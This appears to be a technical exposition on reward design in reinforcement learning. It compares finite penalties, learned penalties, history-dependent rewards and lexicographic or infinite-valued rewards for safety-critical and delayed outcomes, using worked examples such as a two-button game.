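In many tasks every policy carries some risk of failure, so an infinite penalty gives every policy the same infinitely bad score. Researchers who study route planning therefore use a two-stage rule. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) explains that the planner first finds the policies most likely to reach the goal, then picks the one with the lowest cost, counting only successful runs. Planners can use a finite penalty instead, but it is unclear how that penalty relates to the resulting probability of failure.

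In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) try to make that relationship precise. Their agent doesn't discount rewards, and each run ends when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state. They call the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe the Minmax penalty, and they calculate it from two properties of the environment.

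- **Diameter.** The longest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end.
- **Controllability.** A measure of how far the agent's actions affect safety. For each pair of policies, take the starting state where their chances of a safe ending differ most. The controllability is the smallest of these differences.

(Read literally, the second definition includes pairs of equally safe policies, which would make the controllability 0 in most environments. It makes sense only for pairs that differ in risk.)

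If the range of rewards includes 0, their formula amounts to

P > (r_max − r_min) × diameter / controllability,

and P must also be at least as large as the worst ordinary loss. Switching to a safer policy can cost the agent at most (r_max − r_min) × diameter in ordinary rewards. In return, it lowers the risk of failure by at least the controllability, so P times that reduction has to outweigh the cost. The proof for finite Markov environments rests on a similar division of the largest possible loss by the smallest difference in chance.

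In the cancer trial, a month's score apart from death could range from −10 to 20, so two treatments could differ by at most 180 over six months. If the smallest difference in risk between two dosing policies were one percentage point, the formula would give a penalty for death of 18,000, whereas Zhao and colleagues used 60.

### The four-state example

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with an environment of four states: a start, an unsafe end, a goal and a state in between. Every step gives a reward of −1. The published figures fit the following rules. From the start, the first action leads to the in-between state and the second to the unsafe end, but with some slip chance each action has the other's effect. From the in-between state, the agent reaches the goal on its next step unless it slips, in which case it stays where it is.

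Without slips, the route to the goal takes two steps and costs 2, while the unsafe end is one step away. With a penalty P of 1, the agent heads for the unsafe end because it has the lower cost. Any P above 2 sends the agent to the goal. The next table compares the formula with the P that is actually enough, calculated from the expected cost of each action.

| Slip chance | Controllability | Diameter | P from the formula | P that is enough |
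|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | about 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 12.5 | 11 |

In the last row, the second action is safer because the actions usually have the opposite of their intended effect. The penalty there must be large because the agent expects to spend ten steps in the in-between state, and ending in the unsafe state would spare it the negative reward for those steps.

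The 2023 paper claims that its formula is exact and that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy. The middle row contradicts this, since a P of 5 is half the formula's value and still makes the agent choose the safer action. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues have since changed the theorem. Their poster for *ROSARL* (2024) claims only that the Minmax penalty lies between two bounds, which they derive from the diameter and the controllability. They also report that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large environment. For a small, known environment, a designer can still calculate a P that is large enough, but it may be several times larger than necessary.

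### Learning the penalty during training

An agent in a new environment doesn't know the diameter or the controllability. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of this work, bases the penalty on the agent's own estimates instead. Many learning programs estimate the total reward the agent can expect from each state. The agent records the lowest and highest of these estimates, and whenever it enters an unsafe state, the program replaces its reward with a penalty equal to the difference between them. For example, if the estimates run from −0.8 to 0.9, P is 1.7.

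The 2023 paper explains the reasoning behind this rule. The spread of the estimates replaces (r_max − r_min) × diameter, and the rule treats controllability as 1, which is correct if the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach a safe goal. In a stochastic environment, accidents lower the lowest estimate, so P rises automatically.

The penalty P may also rise too far. If the agent keeps visiting states from which failure is certain, its estimate for those states approaches −P. For example, if the highest estimate is 1 and P is 5, the spread approaches about 6, which becomes the new P, and the next spread is about 7. The rule itself does not limit this growth.

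The first test in the 2023 paper was a small grid in which the agent had to walk around a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -0.1 for each step, and a random action replaced its choice a quarter of the time. It trained with Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results of 70 runs. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When random actions were more frequent, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but it still failed more often because it started next to the lava.

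A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI in which a robot crosses a plane to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The researchers modified one task so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Over ten runs, a standard learning method and two methods that limit the number of collisions all learned to take short, risky routes. The standard method with the learned penalty failed much less often but collected less reward, partly because the task rewards the robot for moving towards the goal and safe routes are less direct.

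This comparison shows that a collision penalty of 1 was too small for the standard method, and that an agent can find a better penalty on its own. It is weaker evidence for the particular rule the agent used, because another penalty well above 1 might have worked too. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also note that their agents became very risk-averse, and that the 2023 method applies only to unsafe states that end the run.

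### What a very large penalty costs

Every P above the threshold is safe in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large one can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble in practice. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Thomas and colleagues found the same trade-off as in the lava grid. When they fixed P at larger values, their robots committed substantially fewer violations but took longer to learn to earn rewards.

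The learner with a step size of 0.1, which left the blue button too early, would have the same trouble. Suppose a useful action gives a reward of 1, except for a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident, and the alternative gives 0. With P = 1,000,000, the risk of an accident lowers the expected reward by only 0.1 per try, so the action is still worth taking. But after a single accident, the learner needs 110 more tries before it rates the action above 0. If it tries the action once every 100 rounds, it mostly avoids a good action for about 11,000 rounds. With P = 100, it would need only 22 tries, or about 2,200 rounds.

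The problem gets worse when a designer wants several grades of harm, as for the surgeon. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, make each penalty a fixed multiple of the next smaller one. In an environment without chance, this multiple is the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid a bad region. To guarantee the right order, it has to be at least as large as the longest detour the agent might need.

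If a step costs 0.1 and the multiple is 50, the ladder runs 0.1, 5, 250, 12,500 and so on. Leahy and colleagues note that it could continue forever with real numbers, but not with the numbers a computer can store. The limit can come early because many neural networks use single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. At the ladder's sixth entry, 31,250,000, neighbouring numbers in this format are 2 apart. If the agent adds a step cost of 0.1 to that penalty, the 0.1 is lost in rounding, so the agent can't distinguish a short route from a slightly longer one.

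Well before that point, the penalties made it harder for the agents to settle on a policy during training, and early exploration brought very negative rewards. Leahy and colleagues dealt with this by adding the penalties only after the agent could reach its goals. They also found that a smaller multiple than their proofs require was often enough and sped up learning.

### Dangers the agent hasn't met

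A penalty of the right size has no effect on a learner that doesn't connect it with the actions that lead to failure. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a safer policy produces fewer violations, which leaves the agent with fewer examples from which to learn where the danger begins. Its estimate of what is safe then gets worse, which can make the policy less safe again. Instead of relying on a penalty, some designers put a filter between the agent and its environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (2026) reports no violations during training with such a filter.

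The formulas and filters also require somebody to specify what counts as unsafe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a large negative number without that specification, for agents in general environments where the whole history may matter. The designer makes the agent believe that some rewards could be as low as −P, even if it has never received one that low. The agent then has a reason to avoid untried schemes, since they might lead to such a reward. It can leave exploration to a mentor, whose help it needs less and less often.

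The paper, a preliminary version, proves two properties of this agent. First, its average shortfall per step compared with its best mentor shrinks towards zero. Second, for any sufficiently simple event that a program can check for, the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor has. The second property protects against new kinds of disaster that are simple enough to describe, but not against one that a mentor has already caused.

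## A finite reward that grows with the wait

Since the planner leaves blue when the stand-in is a single finite number, a critic can propose a finite reward that grows with the wait. Alexander raises this reply himself, letting blue press number 2ʲ give a reward of 1,000,000 × 2ʲ. The reward is then a million at press 1, two million at press 2 and about a billion at press 1,024, doubling whenever the wait does.

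The critic's schedule works forever for a planner that doesn't discount. If the next reward is n presses away, it arrives on press 2n and is 2,000,000 × n, or two million for each press of the wait, compared with 1 for red. Far smaller rewards would also work, since each one only has to exceed the number of presses in its wait. Press 1,048,576 ends a wait of 524,288 presses, so a reward of 524,289 is enough there, while the critic's schedule gives about a trillion.

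The schedule also keeps the averaging learner on blue. Its average is lowest just before each reward, when it is exactly 1,000,000 (after 1,023 presses, for example, it has received 1,023 million). The learner with a step size of 0.1 still leaves too early, though at press 418 instead of press 238.

### Why ordinary discounting defeats it

Alexander doesn't discuss discounting here, but under the condition for a worthwhile wait, a discounting planner eventually refuses to wait even though the reward keeps growing. At γ = 0.99, the reward at the end of a wait of n presses must exceed 99 × (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1). After press 1,024, this threshold is about 2.9 million and the next reward is about 2 billion, so the planner now accepts a wait that it refused before. After press 2,048, the next reward is about 4.1 billion, but the threshold has risen to about 86 billion. At the moment of choice, that reward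 is worth less than 5, while the red presses it would displace are worth about 100.

So the planner leaves after press 2,048 instead of press 1,024, having gained one more blue reward.

| Discount factor γ | Leaves blue with M = 1,000,000 | Leaves blue with the growing reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | after press 128 | after press 256 |
| 0.99 | after press 1,024 | after press 2,048 |
| 0.999 | after press 8,192 | after press 32,768 |
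| 0.9999 | after press 65,536 | after press 262,144 |
| no discounting | after press 1,048,576 | never |

A larger multiplier hardly helps. At γ = 0.99, the critic would have to raise it from a million to about 21 million to win one more reward, and to about 9 × 10¹⁵ to win the one after that.

### How fast the rewards would have to grow

Call the threshold for a wait of n presses T(n). At γ = 0.99, doubling the wait changes it as follows:

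T(2n) = 2T(n) + T(n)²/99.

Once T(n) is large, the squared term dominates, so each new threshold is roughly the square of the previous one, divided by 99. A reward that doubles each time, or is multiplied by any other fixed number, therefore eventually falls below the threshold.

One schedule that grows fast enough to offset discounting gives a reward of γ⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾/(1 − γ) at the end of a wait of n presses. Discounting cancels the factor γ⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, so the reward is worth 1/(1 − γ) at the moment of choice. This equals the value of pressing red forever and is slightly more than the value of the red presses the planner gives up. At γ = 0.99, the reward starts at 100 and grows by about 1% with each further press of the wait.

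These rewards soon become too large to store. The reward for a wait of 65,536 presses is about 10²⁸⁸, and the next is about 10⁵⁷⁴, which is too large for double precision. The planner would get no further than press 131,072, the same point where it stopped with the largest constant M that the format can hold.

The critic has a better argument if the discounting changes. Suppose the planner weights the k-th press of the run by 1/(k(k + 1)), as Hutter recommends, and faces the original schedule of 1,000,000 × 2ʲ. After a blue reward on press n, the next one is worth 1,000,000/(2n + 1), while pressing red for the rest of the run is worth 1/(n + 1). The blue reward is worth more than 500,000 times as much, however long the wait is. Delaying it for a few red presses also loses more value than those presses add, so this planner never leaves blue.

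Even where the growing reward works, it has no upper bound. Majeed and Hutter's convergence theorem assumes bounded rewards, so it does not guarantee that a learner trained on this reward will converge.

### Does the growing reward hard-code the answer?

Alexander rejects the reply for a different reason. He says the critic is just hard-coding the correct actions into the reward, which is possible only because the game is simple enough for us to understand completely. He expects this to become intractable in the complicated environments where artificial general intelligence would be useful.

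The critic can answer that every reward, including ω, gives the agent information about what the designer wants. But to use ω, the designer only needs to know what the outcome is worth. The growing reward also requires the designer to know something about how long the outcome takes and, with discounting, the value of γ.

A clock that measures the waits as they happen does not supply this knowledge. Suppose the designer knows nothing about the schedule and makes each blue reward worth a million for every press, red or blue, since the last blue reward (or since the start, for the first). In a run of 1,000,000 presses, the total from blue is then a million times the position of the last press that produced a blue reward, no matter how many came before it. The best plan is to press red 999,999 times and then blue once. This plan collects one blue reward, whereas an agent that valued blue at ω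 would have collected twenty.

Alexander's version avoids this because it counts only blue presses. To write it, the designer has to know that blue presses bring the next reward closer and red presses don't, which is most of what there is to know about the game. The objection still holds, although "hard-coding" slightly overstates it, since the designer needn't know that the rewards fall on powers of two.

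### Penalties that an agent sets for itself

The learned penalty for unsafe states is the best evidence against Alexander's expectation that such engineering becomes intractable. Nangue Tasse and colleagues share his worry about designers and consider it impractical for a person to specify the penalties for every task a general agent might face. Their agent instead sets the penalty from its own value estimates, without a model of the environment. In one test, a simulated robot had to get around a large hazard while random actions sometimes replaced its own. Over five runs at each noise level, more frequent random actions had little effect on its failure rate or total reward.

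The designer still has to mark the unsafe states, and the method treats them all as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues want breaking a vase to count as less bad than hitting a baby. They suggest weighting each kind of harm, but someone would have to choose the weights.

The approach fails in Alexander's game for a more basic reason. The agent bases its estimates on experience, but the next wait is always twice as long as any it has completed. At γ = 0.99, an agent that has just finished a wait of 1,024 presses needed a reward above 2.9 million for that wait, and it can't tell from that experience alone that the next one requires 86 billion. It could notice that the waits double and extrapolate, but then it would be using a model of the environment. The theory behind the penalty also assumes bounded rewards and a limit on the expected length of a run, whereas the two-button game never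 ends.

Other methods adjust a penalty throughout training. The method in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) raises the weight on unsafe behaviour as its measured cost approaches a safety threshold and lowers it when the cost is well below. The paper warns that large weights can destabilise learning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies a penalty factor by a constant whenever violations exceed a tolerance, up to a fixed maximum. If waits have no limit, a penalty capped this way would eventually fail, just as a fixed M does.

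### Rewards that depend on history

The growing reward depends on how often the agent has pressed blue, which the blank panel doesn't show. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) traces the formal study of rewards that depend on the entire history to work by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996.

Many such rewards need little memory. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a device with finitely many internal states that change as the agent acts. The reward can depend on the device's state as well as the environment's, and it becomes Markov once the agent's state includes both. A device with 100 states could run the 100-press cycle. But no finite device can keep an unlimited count, so none can produce Alexander's growing reward.

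*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) raises the question of whether the state must also change to keep the Markov property when rewards depend on history. In the two-button game, adding the screen with the count is such a change. In at least one case, ordinary aims require the reward to depend on the past, even though the critic might seem to be cheating by allowing it.

### Work or play

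*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) considers an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Playing gives 0.5 and working gives 0.3, but the agent discounts play by a factor of 0.5 a day and work by a factor of 0.9. It values a plan by adding the two discounted sums.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
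| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

No Markov reward can rank the best plan above every other plan. The agent's situation is the same every day, and under a Markov reward some policy that always takes the same action in the same situation is optimal. So either always playing or always working would be at least as good as the best plan.

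Pitis proves that the problem is general. He assumes that each aim and their combination satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and rank tomorrow's plans the same way today as they will tomorrow. He also assumes that the combination is indifferent between two plans whenever every aim is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combination's value is then a weighted sum of the aims' values, plus a constant. For two aims, the argument is roughly as follows.

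1. Today, the first aim counts its value from tomorrow onwards at γ₁ and the second at γ₂. In the weighted sum, these future values carry the weights w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂.
2. Tomorrow, the same two values carry the weights w₁ and w₂. If the combination has a single discount factor γ, today's weights must be w₁γ and w₂γ.
3. The two values can vary independently, so the weights must match, which requires γ₁ = γ = γ₂.

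If the discount factors differ, some assumption has to be relaxed, and Pitis lets the weights depend on history. Each day, he multiplies each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor. On the first day, play has weight 0.5 and work 0.3. On the second, play has 0.25 and work 0.27, and after that the ratio of work's weight to play's grows each day. The agent plays once and then works, as planned. It needs to store only one extra number per aim, not its whole history.

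The aims can even reward the same thing and differ only in how they discount the future. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes two hotel owners, Alice and Bob, who each earn $3 million a year. They can each make a one-time investment of $1 million and earn $6 million in every later year. Alice multiplies the value of earnings by 2/3 for each year of delay, and Bob by 1/3. Their combined value is $13 million if they invest at once, $13.5 million if they never invest, and about $14.1 million if they wait exactly two years, so whoever runs the hotel for them has to keep track of how many years have passed.

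### Two discount factors for two buttons

Pitis doesn't discuss Alexander's game, but his scheme gives the critic a better growing reward than the one Alexander supplied. Suppose the designer values a blue reward at 1,000,000 and discounts it by 0.9999 per press, but discounts red rewards by 0.99. A planner that updates its weights in Pitis's way never switches to red. After press 1,024, the next blue reward counts for about 815,000, and the red presses the planner would give up to reach it count for about 0.003 in total. Both figures shrink as the run goes on, but red's shrinks much faster. If both buttons had the same discount factor, whether 0.9999 or 0.99, the planner would eventually switch to red.

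Pitis's theorem lets the designer choose the overall discount factor. At 0.99, the blue reward grows by about 1% per press. At 0.9999, the blue reward stays at 1,000,000 and the red reward shrinks by about 1% per press, so the rewards stay bounded.

Bahmani and colleagues prove a related result for finite Markov environments. After some number of steps, the best strategy follows the most patient party's aims and uses the other parties' aims only to break ties, in order of patience. This lexicographic comparison arises from finite rewards alone. The number of steps can be large if the discount factors are close, as in an example with factors of 10/19 and 11/21, where it takes 762 steps.

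This helps the critic answer the charge of hard-coding, because the weights depend on the designer's patience rather than on a count of blue presses. But the designer still needs to know the environment. If blue gave a reward on presses 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each number the square of the one before, the same planner would stop pressing blue after press 65,536, and any other discount factor below 1 for blue would eventually fail too. Discounting both buttons alike doesn't help, because the ratio between the two weights then stays the same.

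Pitis also has a reservation about letting the first day's preferences govern all later ones, as his scheme does. As a compromise, he proposes letting the weights drift back towards their starting values. In the two-button game, red's weight would then stop shrinking towards zero, and the planner would leave blue after all.

Pitis's theorem cannot justify replacing ω with a finite number either, because the axioms he imposes on every aim include continuity. The planner that never leaves blue still values a blue reward at 1,000,000, so it would prefer a sure red reward to a small enough chance of a blue one.

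## The two buttons with the infinite reward kept

A designer who values the blue reward at ω can let the agent calculate with ω itself instead of a finite replacement. The agent then needs rules for adding to ω, discounting it and multiplying it by a probability. Many programming languages have a built-in "infinity" with such rules, but they erase nearly every difference that should affect the agent's choices.

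### What plain infinity leaves out

Philosophers know this problem from Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for believing in God. If God exists, believers receive an infinite reward, so belief has infinite expected value even if God's existence is unlikely. Duff (1986) and later Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, pointed out that many other strategies have the same expected value. For example, someone could roll a fair die and believe only if it lands on a chosen number. This strategy also has infinite expected value, because a sixth of infinity is still infinity. *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* gives the die example but disputes the objection.

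In Alexander's game, the first blue press gives a reward of ω. If that reward were plain infinity instead, an agent that presses blue once and red forever after would have the same infinite expected total as one that always presses blue. So would an agent that rolls a die once and presses red forever unless it shows a six, in which case it presses blue. Only policies with no chance of ever pressing blue would score worse.

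Hájek quotes Pascal's remark that "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it", and takes it to mean that salvation is the best thing possible. In *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, Herzberg (2011) describes the resulting difficulty that an infinite value seemingly can't both stay the same when a finite amount is added and shrink when multiplied by a number below 1. If an infinite value I satisfies I + 1 = I, subtracting I from both sides gives 1 = 0, so a system that keeps the usual rules of arithmetic has to make I + 1 larger than I.

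Pascal may need both properties, but the designer of the two-button game needs only the shrinking. An agent that can't reach another blue reward before its run ends should spend its remaining presses on red, so a blue reward plus a red one should be worth more than a blue reward alone.

### Three number systems with infinities

Alexander considers three number systems that contain the real numbers as well as infinite ones. In all of them, half of ω is less than ω, and 0.99 × ω has a definite value.

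The simplest are formal Laurent series. These are sums of powers of a symbol ε, each multiplied by a real number, with only finitely many negative powers. The number ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number, and ε⁻¹ is larger than every real number. To compare two series, one finds the lowest power at which they differ and compares the numbers in front of it. In one of Alexander's examples, 999999ε⁵ is less than 0.00001ε⁴, because the first series has 0 in front of ε⁴. If ε⁻¹ represents the blue reward and 1 the red one, then

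ε⁻¹ + 1 > ε⁻¹ > 0.5ε⁻¹ > 1,000,000.

Alexander thinks these series could be fairly practical for simple environments and would be enough for the cancer patient whose death should count as infinitely bad, but he doubts that they are enough for general intelligence. An environment could have an endless sequence of outcomes, each infinitely better than the one before, and one more outcome infinitely better than all of them. The outcomes in the sequence could have the values 1, ε⁻¹, ε⁻², ε⁻³ and so on, but no value would be left for the top outcome. Every Laurent series has a lowest power, say ε⁻ᵏ, so the sequence exceeds it at ε⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. Alexander says sequences of this kind occur among the strengths of mathematical theories.

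Hyperreal numbers avoid this limit, but they are much harder to use. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2024) introduces them through an election. A hyperreal number stands for an infinite list of real numbers, one for each whole number n. To compare two lists, each n votes for the list with the larger entry at position n. The list n² beats the list n because its entry is larger at every position except 0 and 1, where the two are equal.

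With endlessly many voters, someone has to define a majority. The definition, called a free ultrafilter, must meet these conditions:

- For any group of voters, either the group or everyone outside it is a majority, but not both.
- Adding voters to a majority leaves it a majority.
- The voters who belong to both of two majorities also form a majority.
- No single voter is a majority.

So no finite group is a majority. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but that nobody can write one down explicitly. Alexander therefore expects hyperreal rewards will probably never be of practical use, although they might help prove general results about agents.

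Alexander and Pedersen show how hyperreals can distinguish between agents with the same expected reward. An agent in the Garden of Eden gets a total reward of 1 if it never takes a forbidden action and 0 if it ever does. One agent takes the action with probability 0.0001% on every turn, and another with probability 99.999%. Both will eventually take it with probability 1, so both have an expected reward of 0. But after any finite number of turns, the first agent is more likely to have resisted so far. If each agent's score is the hyperreal given by its list of these probabilities, both scores are infinitely small, but the first agent's is larger.

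The third system, the surreal numbers, contains the other two. John Conway discovered it while studying two-player games such as Go. It is built in stages, with each new number filling a gap between older ones. For example, ω is the first number above all the whole numbers, and ω − 1 is the first number above all the whole numbers and below ω. This gives

ω/2 < ω − 1 < ω < ω + 1.

Alexander considers the surreals the most promising candidate for general intelligence, but he hesitates to call them practical. A program would need sophisticated symbolic logic to work with all but the simplest. No program could handle every stage of their construction, so each agent would be limited to environments whose rewards come from the stages it can handle.

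Every value in the two-button game has the form aω + b, where a and b are real numbers. All three number systems compare such values by a first, and by b only if the a's are equal. This is the lexicographic comparison of the pairs (a, b), where a blue reward is (1, 0) and a red one is (0, 1). All three systems therefore give the same results in this game, though the results depend heavily on the scoring rule.

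### The game replayed with pairs

Alexander doesn't work out what an agent with a true ω would do in his game, but it follows from the rules. The table compares three policies for a planner that knows the schedule, with each scoring rule applied to the two entries separately.

| Scoring rule | Always blue | Red once, then blue forever | Red forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | (6.378, 0) | (6.314, 1) | (0, 100) |
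| Long-run average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Total after 1,000 presses | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | (0, 1,000) |
| Total after 1,024 presses | (11, 0) | (10, 1) | (0, 1,024) |

As before, the discounting planner never presses red, because that would delay later blue rewards. With a true ω, the hyperbolic agent that kept postponing its return to blue when the reward was finite never leaves blue either, because a delay of one press lowers its first entry too.

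This depends on exact arithmetic. After press 131,072, the next ω is worth about 10⁻⁵⁷² of an immediate one, but the smallest positive number in double precision is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. A program using double precision would round the first entry to 0 for both buttons, so the buttons would tie and the program would choose red based on the second entry. A planner using the largest finite M that double precision can hold leaves blue after the same press. Storing logarithms instead would keep the agent on blue for far longer.

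With the long-run average, the planner chooses red even though blue's reward is ω. Blue's average falls towards 0 as the waits grow, so the first entry is 0 for every policy and the planner decides by the second. If blue instead gives its reward on every 100th press, its average is (0.01, 0), so the planner chooses blue under the same rule.

The average can also be the same for policies that a designer would find very different. Suppose an agent presses blue on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on (the square numbers), and red on all the others. After a million rounds it has pressed blue 1,000 times and has the total (10, 999,000). It will keep collecting infinite rewards forever, at ever longer intervals, but its long-run average is (0, 1), the same as if it always pressed red.

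Running totals give no stable answer, because the lead keeps switching between the two policies forever. "Always blue" is ahead of "red once, then blue forever" after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 presses and so on, when it has just received a blue reward that the other policy will get one press later. At all other counts, the two have the same number of blue rewards and the second policy is ahead by one red reward. Over the first 1,048,576 presses, "always blue" leads 21 times and the second policy leads 1,048,555 times.

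No policy is best if we rank policies by which one leads at nearly every count. Pressing red twice at the start beats pressing it once, three times beats twice, and so on without end. An agent that keeps adding one more red press ends up pressing red forever, and at every count it is behind an agent that always presses blue.

Hyperreal numbers would rank the two policies, but only arbitrarily. A policy ranks higher if its total is larger at a majority of press counts, where a free ultrafilter defines "majority". Always blue has the larger total when the press count is a power of two, and its rival has the larger total at all other counts. The powers of two are a majority under some free ultrafilters but not others, so the winner depends on which one the designer picks.

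Keeping ω therefore produces the behaviour Alexander wants if the agent discounts its rewards or adds them up over a run with a known end, but not if it uses the long-run average or endless running totals. This weakens his diagnosis, because he blames the agent's switch to red on the finite reward, and under the long-run average the agent also switches when the reward is infinite.

### A theorem for rewards that are lists

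Shakerinava and colleagues give a general theory of agents whose rewards are lists compared lexicographically. They call one step's result an event e, and write τ for the sequence of events that follows it. They assume completeness, transitivity and independence, as in Hausner's theorem, plus a condition called memorylessness. This means that an event either leaves all preferences about what comes next unchanged or makes what comes next irrelevant, as a death might. They prove that preferences meet these conditions if and only if some lexicographic utility u satisfies

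u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where e·τ is the event followed by the rest of the sequence, r(e) is a list of rewards, and Γ(e) is a table of multipliers that plays the role of a discount factor. For lists of two numbers, this becomes

- **first entry:** r₁ + Γ₁₁u₁(τ)
- **second entry:** r₂ + Γ₂₁u₁(τ) + Γ₂₂u₂(τ)

The second entry of the future never contributes to the first entry of the present, so no amount of red reward can add up to a fraction of ω. The pairs in the two-button game are the simplest case, with Γ₁₁ = Γ₂₂ = γ and Γ₂₁ = 0.

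Their theorem about optimal policies requires finitely many states and actions, and multipliers below 1 on the diagonal (Γ₁₁, Γ₂₂ and so on). Under these conditions, a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it always chooses a lexicographically best action according to the optimal values. At least one fixed deterministic policy does this. The proof keeps only the actions that are best for the first entry, treats what remains as a smaller ordinary Markov decision process for the second entry, and continues down the list.

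A common alternative is to maximise reward while keeping some measure of harm below a set limit. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best policy may then have to choose actions at random, and that the best fixed policy can depend on where the agent starts.

The 100-press cycle meets the theorem's conditions if the agent can see the count. Alexander's game doesn't, since it has infinitely many counts. Always pressing blue is still optimal there with discounting, but we know this only from the direct argument about delay.

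The condition on the multipliers matters even in a tiny environment. Suppose the blue button gives ω only the first time the agent presses it, and red always gives 1. The agent discounts red rewards by 0.99 but doesn't discount ω, so Γ₁₁ = 1. If it presses red k times, then blue, then red forever, its score is (1, 100 − 0.99ᵏ). Pressing red once more before blue always improves the score, so there is no best policy, and an agent that keeps waiting never gets ω. If the agent also discounts ω by 0.99, it presses blue immediately.

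Shakerinava and colleagues' model of an infinitely bad outcome has Γ₁₁ = 1, since a death counts equally whether it comes early or late. Their theorem on optimal policies therefore doesn't cover the case that motivates their work. But in a finite environment, the agent can still safely take whichever action leads to the lowest eventual risk, because putting off a disaster forever is as good as avoiding it, whereas an agent that puts off a reward forever never gets it.

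They also compare lexicographic planning with penalties when a route can cut through an unsafe region. The penalty leads to a shorter route that spends some time in the region, while the lexicographic planner goes around it. An infinite penalty can differ from every finite one. Suppose a car can choose any speed x from 0 to 1, with a benefit of x and a risk of x². With a finite penalty P, the best speed is 1/(2P), which is above 0 however large P is. The lexicographic planner picks 0, so the car never moves. With P = 1,000,000 the car hardly moves either, and most designers would probably conclude that they didn't want an infinite penalty.

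### Algorithms that learn in order of priority

A planner can compare exact values, but a learner has only estimates. Two actions that are equally good for the first reward will almost never have exactly equal estimates, so a strict lexicographic rule would choose between them based on random error and ignore the second reward.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by allowing a tolerance τ, which here is a small number rather than a sequence of events. Its version of Q-learning keeps a separate table of estimates for each reward. In each state, it first selects every action whose estimate for the first reward is within τ of the best. Among these, it selects the actions within τ of the best for the second reward, and so on. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses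 a similar tolerance in a planning algorithm.

Skalse and colleagues prove that their method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. The states and actions must be finite in number, and the rewards must be bounded. Either the agent discounts future rewards, or every policy eventually ends the run. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, with suitable step sizes. Finally, τ must be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in the same state. They call this last condition quite strong, because the designer usually can't know the difference in advance. Read literally, it also rules out ties, and then the second reward would never matter. It makes sense if it refers to the smallest non-zero difference.

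In Alexander's game with a visible count, no τ is small enough. At γ = 0.99, pressing red once instead of blue lowers the first entry by 1% of its current value. That value shrinks as the waits grow, so the loss eventually falls below any positive τ.

| After blue press | Loss in the first entry from one red press |
|---|---|
| 128 | about 0.003 |
| 256 | about 0.0008 |
| 512 | about 0.00006 |
| 1,024 | about 0.0000003 |

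At τ = 0.001, an agent with perfect estimates leaves blue after press 256, because it then treats the two buttons as equal on the first entry and prefers red on the second. The planner that replaced ω with a million stayed with blue until press 1,024. To match it, the lexicographic agent needs a smaller τ, such as 0.00001. The tolerance brings back a finite threshold, and a badly chosen τ can be worse than a badly chosen M.

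Even if τ is too large, Skalse and colleagues guarantee that the first reward eventually falls short by at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1. That is small for an ordinary reward, but here it means a tenth of ω, which is worth more than any number of red rewards.

They tested several algorithms of this kind on three simulated tasks with a reward and a safety cost, running each algorithm ten times per task. In a cart-balancing task, all the lexicographic learners became quite safe, and one of them earned the most reward of the safer methods. In a grid with unsafe squares, the lexicographic learner based on Q-learning was the safest of all but earned no reward, while two other lexicographic learners earned the highest rewards and were about as safe as their rivals. In the last task, which was to drive a car across a busy intersection, every method caused about as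 many collisions as an agent acting at random, although the lexicographic learners still increased their reward.

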